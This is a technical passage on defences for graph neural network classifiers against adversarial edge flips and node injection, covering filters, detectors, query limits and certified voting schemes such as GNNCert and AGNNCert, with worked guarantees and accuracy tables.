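An operator can make attacks harder by returning only the predicted class, without class scores or node embeddings. This adds no running costs and blocks the published versions of several attacks. GRABNEL and the four attacks that choose node features by query need class scores, while PEA needs embeddings. However, users also lose information. For example, a chemist who screens compounds can no longer tell a confident prediction from an uncertain one.

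The main disadvantage of having only labels is that the attacker needs more queries. Mu and colleagues' edge-flipping attack used about 1,600 to 1,800 per graph. If each query cost one cent, attacking a graph would cost $16 to $18. That would be expensive for someone altering thousands of threads but would hardly matter to someone with one valuable target.

Hiding the classifier's scores doesn't remove all graded feedback. An attacker who has found one altered graph with a different label can still measure distances to the decision boundary by binary search. Hiding scores therefore works best for graphs far from the boundary, where that first label change is hard to find.

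### Training a detector

Mu and colleagues tested two further defences against their attack. The first was a detector, a separate GNN that labels each incoming graph as normal or altered. They trained it on normal graphs and altered versions of them, using three times as many graphs as in the test set.

Larger changes were easier to detect. At a budget of 0.2, a GIN detector missed 48% of the altered graphs on COIL-DEL, 39% on NCI1 and 13% on IMDB-BINARY. The attack changed the fewest edges on COIL-DEL and the most on IMDB-BINARY. The lowest miss rate of any detector on COIL-DEL was 48%.

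The best detector for NCI1 missed 25% of the altered graphs and wrongly flagged 20% of the normal ones. If 10 of every 1,000 submitted compounds were altered, it would catch seven or eight of them and also flag 198 harmless compounds. An operator who rejected every flagged compound would turn away a fifth of honest users' submissions.

These results depend on the operator knowing which attack to expect. When Mu and colleagues trained the detectors on graphs from a different, gradient-based attack, the detectors missed about 70% of the altered NCI1 graphs. The defences of call-graph detectors had the same weakness.

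The test covered only the attack's finished graphs. Mu and colleagues did not try screening every query, which might interrupt the search before it finished, because many of the earlier queries contain far more flips. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could treat each rejection as a failed attempt and look for a graph that passes both models.

### Removing weak patterns from the adjacency matrix

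The other defence changes the graph before classifying it. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to write the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. It then keeps the strongest patterns and discards the rest, on the theory that an attack mostly affects the weak ones.

Mu and colleagues varied the share of singular values they kept from 5% to 100%. Keeping more than roughly 35% preserved accuracy on unaltered graphs, but the attack still succeeded fairly often. Keeping less made the attack succeed less often but also lowered accuracy on unaltered graphs, sharply on NCI1 and COIL-DEL. Even when they kept only 5%, the attack still succeeded with up to 40% of the altered NCI1 graphs.

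In some tests, removing 95% of the singular values hardly affected clean accuracy. In a 30-node graph, which has 30 singular values, that leaves only one or two patterns. A classifier that performs almost as well with so little of the graph's structure probably made little use of it in the first place.

Mu and colleagues tested both defences only on edge flips. The SVD filter may work poorly against injected nodes. A single added edge alone has singular values of 1, but a new node with nine links forms a star whose largest singular value is √9, or 3. The more links the new node has, the more likely the filter is to keep it and discard parts of the original graph instead.

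### Filters against PEA

Kohli and Sikdar tested two filters against injected nodes, one based on SVD and the other on Jaccard similarity. The Jaccard similarity of two nodes is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The Jaccard filter deletes every edge between two nodes whose similarity is below a threshold. They tested both filters on node classification on Cora, with a simplified graph convolution network as the victim. The table shows the network's accuracy in per cent.

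| Filter | No attack | 1% new nodes | 5% new nodes | 10% new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, threshold 0.01 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 48.3 |
| Jaccard, threshold 0.05 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| SVD, 20 patterns kept | 75.8 | 64.0 | 40.9 | 28.8 |
| SVD, 200 patterns kept | 83.7 | 78.7 | 48.4 | 28.8 |

Without a filter, the network's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 41.2% when the attack added 5% new nodes. The stricter Jaccard filter therefore prevented nearly all the damage, but it lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Keeping 20 patterns gave no protection when the attack added that many nodes.

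SVD probably failed because PEA puts its whole budget into one pattern of links. A filter that keeps the strongest patterns will tend to keep this one. With 5% new nodes on Cora, the budget formula allows the pattern a singular value of up to 25, the same as a star with 625 links.

In these tests, the attacker gave each new node the features of a randomly chosen original node. A check that looked at one node at a time would find nothing unusual, because every node's features come from a real paper. The Jaccard filter still worked because it compares the features of the two nodes joined by each edge, and a randomly chosen paper usually has little in common with the papers the new node links to.

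An attacker could get round this by choosing the features or links more carefully. Suppose a new node has 18 words and a paper has 20. If they share one word, their similarity is 1/37, or 0.027, and the stricter filter deletes the link. If they share two, their similarity is 2/36, or 0.056, and the filter keeps it. QUGIA copies the target's features and changes only some of them, so its links to the target would often pass the filter.

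The filter also doesn't transfer easily to the graph classification datasets. In IMDB-BINARY every node has the same feature, so every edge has a similarity of 1. In NCI1 each atom has one type, so the filter would delete every bond between atoms of different types, including ordinary carbon–oxygen bonds. A distance check might work for COIL-DEL, where features are coordinates. In discussion threads, comparing each reply with the thread might detect messages generated by HMIA-LLM, which are designed to differ in meaning from the original post.

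Checking the input's format is simpler and has fewer side effects. A chemistry program can reject atoms with too many bonds, and a classifier that expects whole edges can reject fractional ones. Kohli and Sikdar recommend enforcing the expected input type in the software. This would block the main version of PEA, but not PEA-D, which uses whole edges.

A network's vulnerability also depends on how it combines messages. With 5% new nodes, PEA lowered a GIN's accuracy on Cora by 52 points when the GIN summed messages from neighbouring nodes, but by 5 when it averaged them. Averaging did not always prevent large losses. GraphSAGE also averages, and it lost 3 points when the new nodes had all-zero features but 55 when their features were random decimals. Real features in Cora are 0 or 1, so a format check would reject those decimals. With valid binary features, GraphSAGE lost between 7 and 9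 points.

### Limiting near-identical queries

An attacker who sends more than a thousand versions of one graph leaves obvious evidence. An operator could store a fingerprint of each query and block users who send too many similar graphs. Mu and colleagues did not test their attack against such a monitor, but the attack's query pattern suggests where one would help.

Node injection should be easier to spot than edge flipping, because the original nodes and the edges between them stay the same in every query. One possible fingerprint is the Weisfeiler-Lehman label count that GRABNEL uses, which doesn't depend on the order of the nodes. After one round of relabelling, each new link changes the label of only one original node, whereas an edge flip changes the labels of two. If an attacker adds three nodes with two links each to a 30-node graph, at least 24 of the original nodes keep their labels.

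A limit of 50 close matches would stop Mu and colleagues' optimisation before it finished its first step, which takes 100 queries. The limit would do much less against attacks that need few queries, such as HMIA-LLM, PEA or inserting nodes without a search. It would do nothing against GAFSI, which never queries the victim. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts, so the operator would have to compare fingerprints across all users.

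Honest users also send near-identical graphs. Chemists often screen series of compounds that differ by a few atoms, and a discussion thread gains one reply at a time, as it would under an injection attack. A strict limit on similar queries would therefore suit a malware scanner better than a drug-screening service or a forum. Even so, software developers also rescan slightly changed programs.

### Certified defences: a vote over parts of the graph

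A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction. The proof covers attackers who know the model's weights, so it also covers label-only attackers, however many queries they make.

Earlier certificates for graph classifiers relied on random noise. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) gave any GNN a guarantee against changes to edges. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the graph, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Because the method estimates the result from a sample, a given certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

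*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the noise with a fixed split of the graph's edges into T groups. A hash function, which always turns the same text into the same number, assigns each edge to a group based on the IDs of its two nodes. Each group of edges forms a subgraph that keeps all the original nodes and features. The classifier labels every subgraph, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

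Adding or deleting one edge affects only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose the winning class has N₁ votes and the runner-up has N₂. The worst an attacker can do with M changed votes is to move all of them from the winner to the runner-up, leaving N₁ − M and N₂ + M. Let t be 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The prediction survives if:

N₁ − M ≥ N₂ + M + t

Solving for M gives the largest number of changed votes that the prediction is certain to survive:

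M = (N₁ − N₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

With T = 30 and a vote of 22 to 8, M is 7 if ties go to the original class, because seven changed votes produce a 15–15 tie and an eighth could change the prediction. If ties go to the runner-up, M is 6. Even with a unanimous vote, M is at most 15, so a larger guarantee requires more subgraphs.

The formula printed in *GNNCert* gives a value of M that is one too high in some cases. For a vote of 16 to 14 in which the runner-up wins ties, it gives M = 1, although changing one vote can produce a 15–15 tie, which the runner-up wins. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses the version above, which correctly gives 0.

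Splitting a graph into many parts also leaves each part with little of the graph's structure. An average NCI1 compound has about 32 bonds, so with T = 30 each subgraph contains all the atoms but only about one bond. The voters must rely mainly on which atoms are present. This makes their votes hard to change by altering bonds, but limits what they can learn from how the atoms connect.

### Why injected nodes need a different split

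An injected node's links can fall into many groups. In the 22–8 example, one new node with eight links in eight groups can change eight votes and overturn the prediction. If a new node links to every node of a 30-node graph, its 30 links will fall into about 19 of the 30 groups on average. Limiting the number of new nodes therefore guarantees very little unless their links are also limited.

Li and Wang's proof for edge splits works for node classification but doesn't carry over to graph classifiers that pool node vectors. They prove that the number of changed votes cannot exceed the number of edges that come with the injected nodes, because a new node without edges in a subgraph cannot affect the vectors of the other nodes. However, a graph classifier also pools the new node's own vector. Every subgraph contains every node, so a single new node could in principle change all 30 votes, even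 with no edges.

In the simplified GIN from the earlier examples, an isolated new node with feature 4 keeps the value 4 after one round and adds it to the pooled sum of every subgraph. Li and Wang mention this effect when they describe their other split, but not in the proof for the edge split. Removing all nodes that have no edges in a subgraph should repair the guarantee, because a new node would then appear only in subgraphs where it has an edge. Xia and colleagues remove isolated nodes only if their features also have a special value such as zero, so an attacker can avoid the removal by choosing other features.

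Splitting the graph by node solves both problems. The hash assigns each node to one group, and each subgraph contains only the nodes of its group and the edges between them. A new node appears in only one subgraph, so it can change only one vote, regardless of its features or number of links. Li and Wang's version for graph classification also adds a node with all-zero features to each subgraph and links it to every other node there, to make up for some of the lost connections.

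The table shows the guarantees for various votes with T = 30 when the original class wins ties. The edge-split column is for a classifier that removes isolated nodes.

| Vote | Votes that may change | New nodes tolerated, edge split, five links each | New nodes tolerated, node split, any number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–0 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 22–8 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 19–11 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 16–14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

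Zhou and colleagues' attack adds at most four nodes to a 30-node graph. With a node split, a vote of 19 to 11 would therefore be enough to ensure that no attack of that size changes the prediction.

Dividing the nodes into T groups loses even more structure, because an edge remains only if both its nodes fall into the same group, which has a probability of about 1/T. For an average NCI1 compound and T = 30, only about one of the 32 bonds would remain across all the subgraphs. A smaller T preserves more bonds but lowers the largest possible guarantee.

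The guarantee also depends on the original nodes keeping their IDs. If someone submits the same molecule with its atoms in a different order, a GNN makes the same prediction, but the hash may put every atom in a different group. The proof doesn't cover this reordering. A social network can prevent it because the platform assigns the account IDs. But whoever submits a molecule or a program usually controls the order of its parts, so the operator would need to derive the IDs in a way the attacker can't manipulate.

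### Certified and clean accuracy

Certified accuracy at size m is the share of test graphs that the voting classifier labels correctly and for which it tolerates at least m changes. Xia and colleagues used a node split to reach 59% certified accuracy on MUTAG for one added or deleted node with any edges. This is the most direct published result for a graph classifier under node injection, but it covers only one node.

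Li and Wang tested larger changes on four datasets, including DD, a set of protein graphs, and AIDS, a set of molecules. Certified accuracy was about 60% for changes of size 10 with both splits. With the edge split, this means 10 changed edges, including those that come with new nodes. With the node split, it can mean 10 new nodes with unlimited links, far more than Zhou and colleagues' attack uses on a graph of average size. Some graphs tolerated up to 25 changes, which requires at least 50 subgraphs.

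Clean accuracy fell only slightly. The table compares an ordinary GCN with the two voting classifiers.

| Dataset | Ordinary GCN | Edge split | Node split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| MUTAG | 71% | 66% | 65% |
| PROTEINS | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| DD | 80% | 79% | 81% |

To get these results, Li and Wang trained the classifier on subgraphs as well as whole graphs. Xia and colleagues also found that this kind of training improved certified accuracy.

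Certified accuracy is useful evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Such a classifier is immune to every attack, and its accuracy equals the share of the class it names. Li and Wang also ran tests on Big-Vul, a set of code graphs with 10,900 vulnerable functions and 7,203 harmless ones. Always answering "vulnerable" would be right about 60% of the time, while the ordinary GCN reached 70% and the voting version 69%. A certified accuracy of 60% on this set would therefore be no better than always giving the same answer.

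The vote also takes more computing time, because the classifier has to run T times. On Big-Vul with T = 30, testing took 65 seconds instead of 2.3. The vote is still faster than the noise-based certificates. On MUTAG, Xia and colleagues' method took 8 seconds to test and the three earlier ones took 25 to 48, because they classified 1,000 random copies of each graph.

Later work has improved the voting method mostly for other tasks. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses node features to predict and restore some of the edges that a split or random noise removes. It also discards low-confidence votes. Restoring edges raised GNNCert's clean accuracy by 12.7% and its certified accuracy by 13.9% on Cora-ML, but this was for node classification under edge changes. Restoring edges this way would be hard on IMDB-BINARY, where all nodes have the same feature.

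*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the vote to attacks on the training data and, for graph classification, tolerates up to 30 changes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also addresses attacks on training data, but only for classifying single nodes. Neither protects a trained graph classifier from nodes that an attacker adds to its input.
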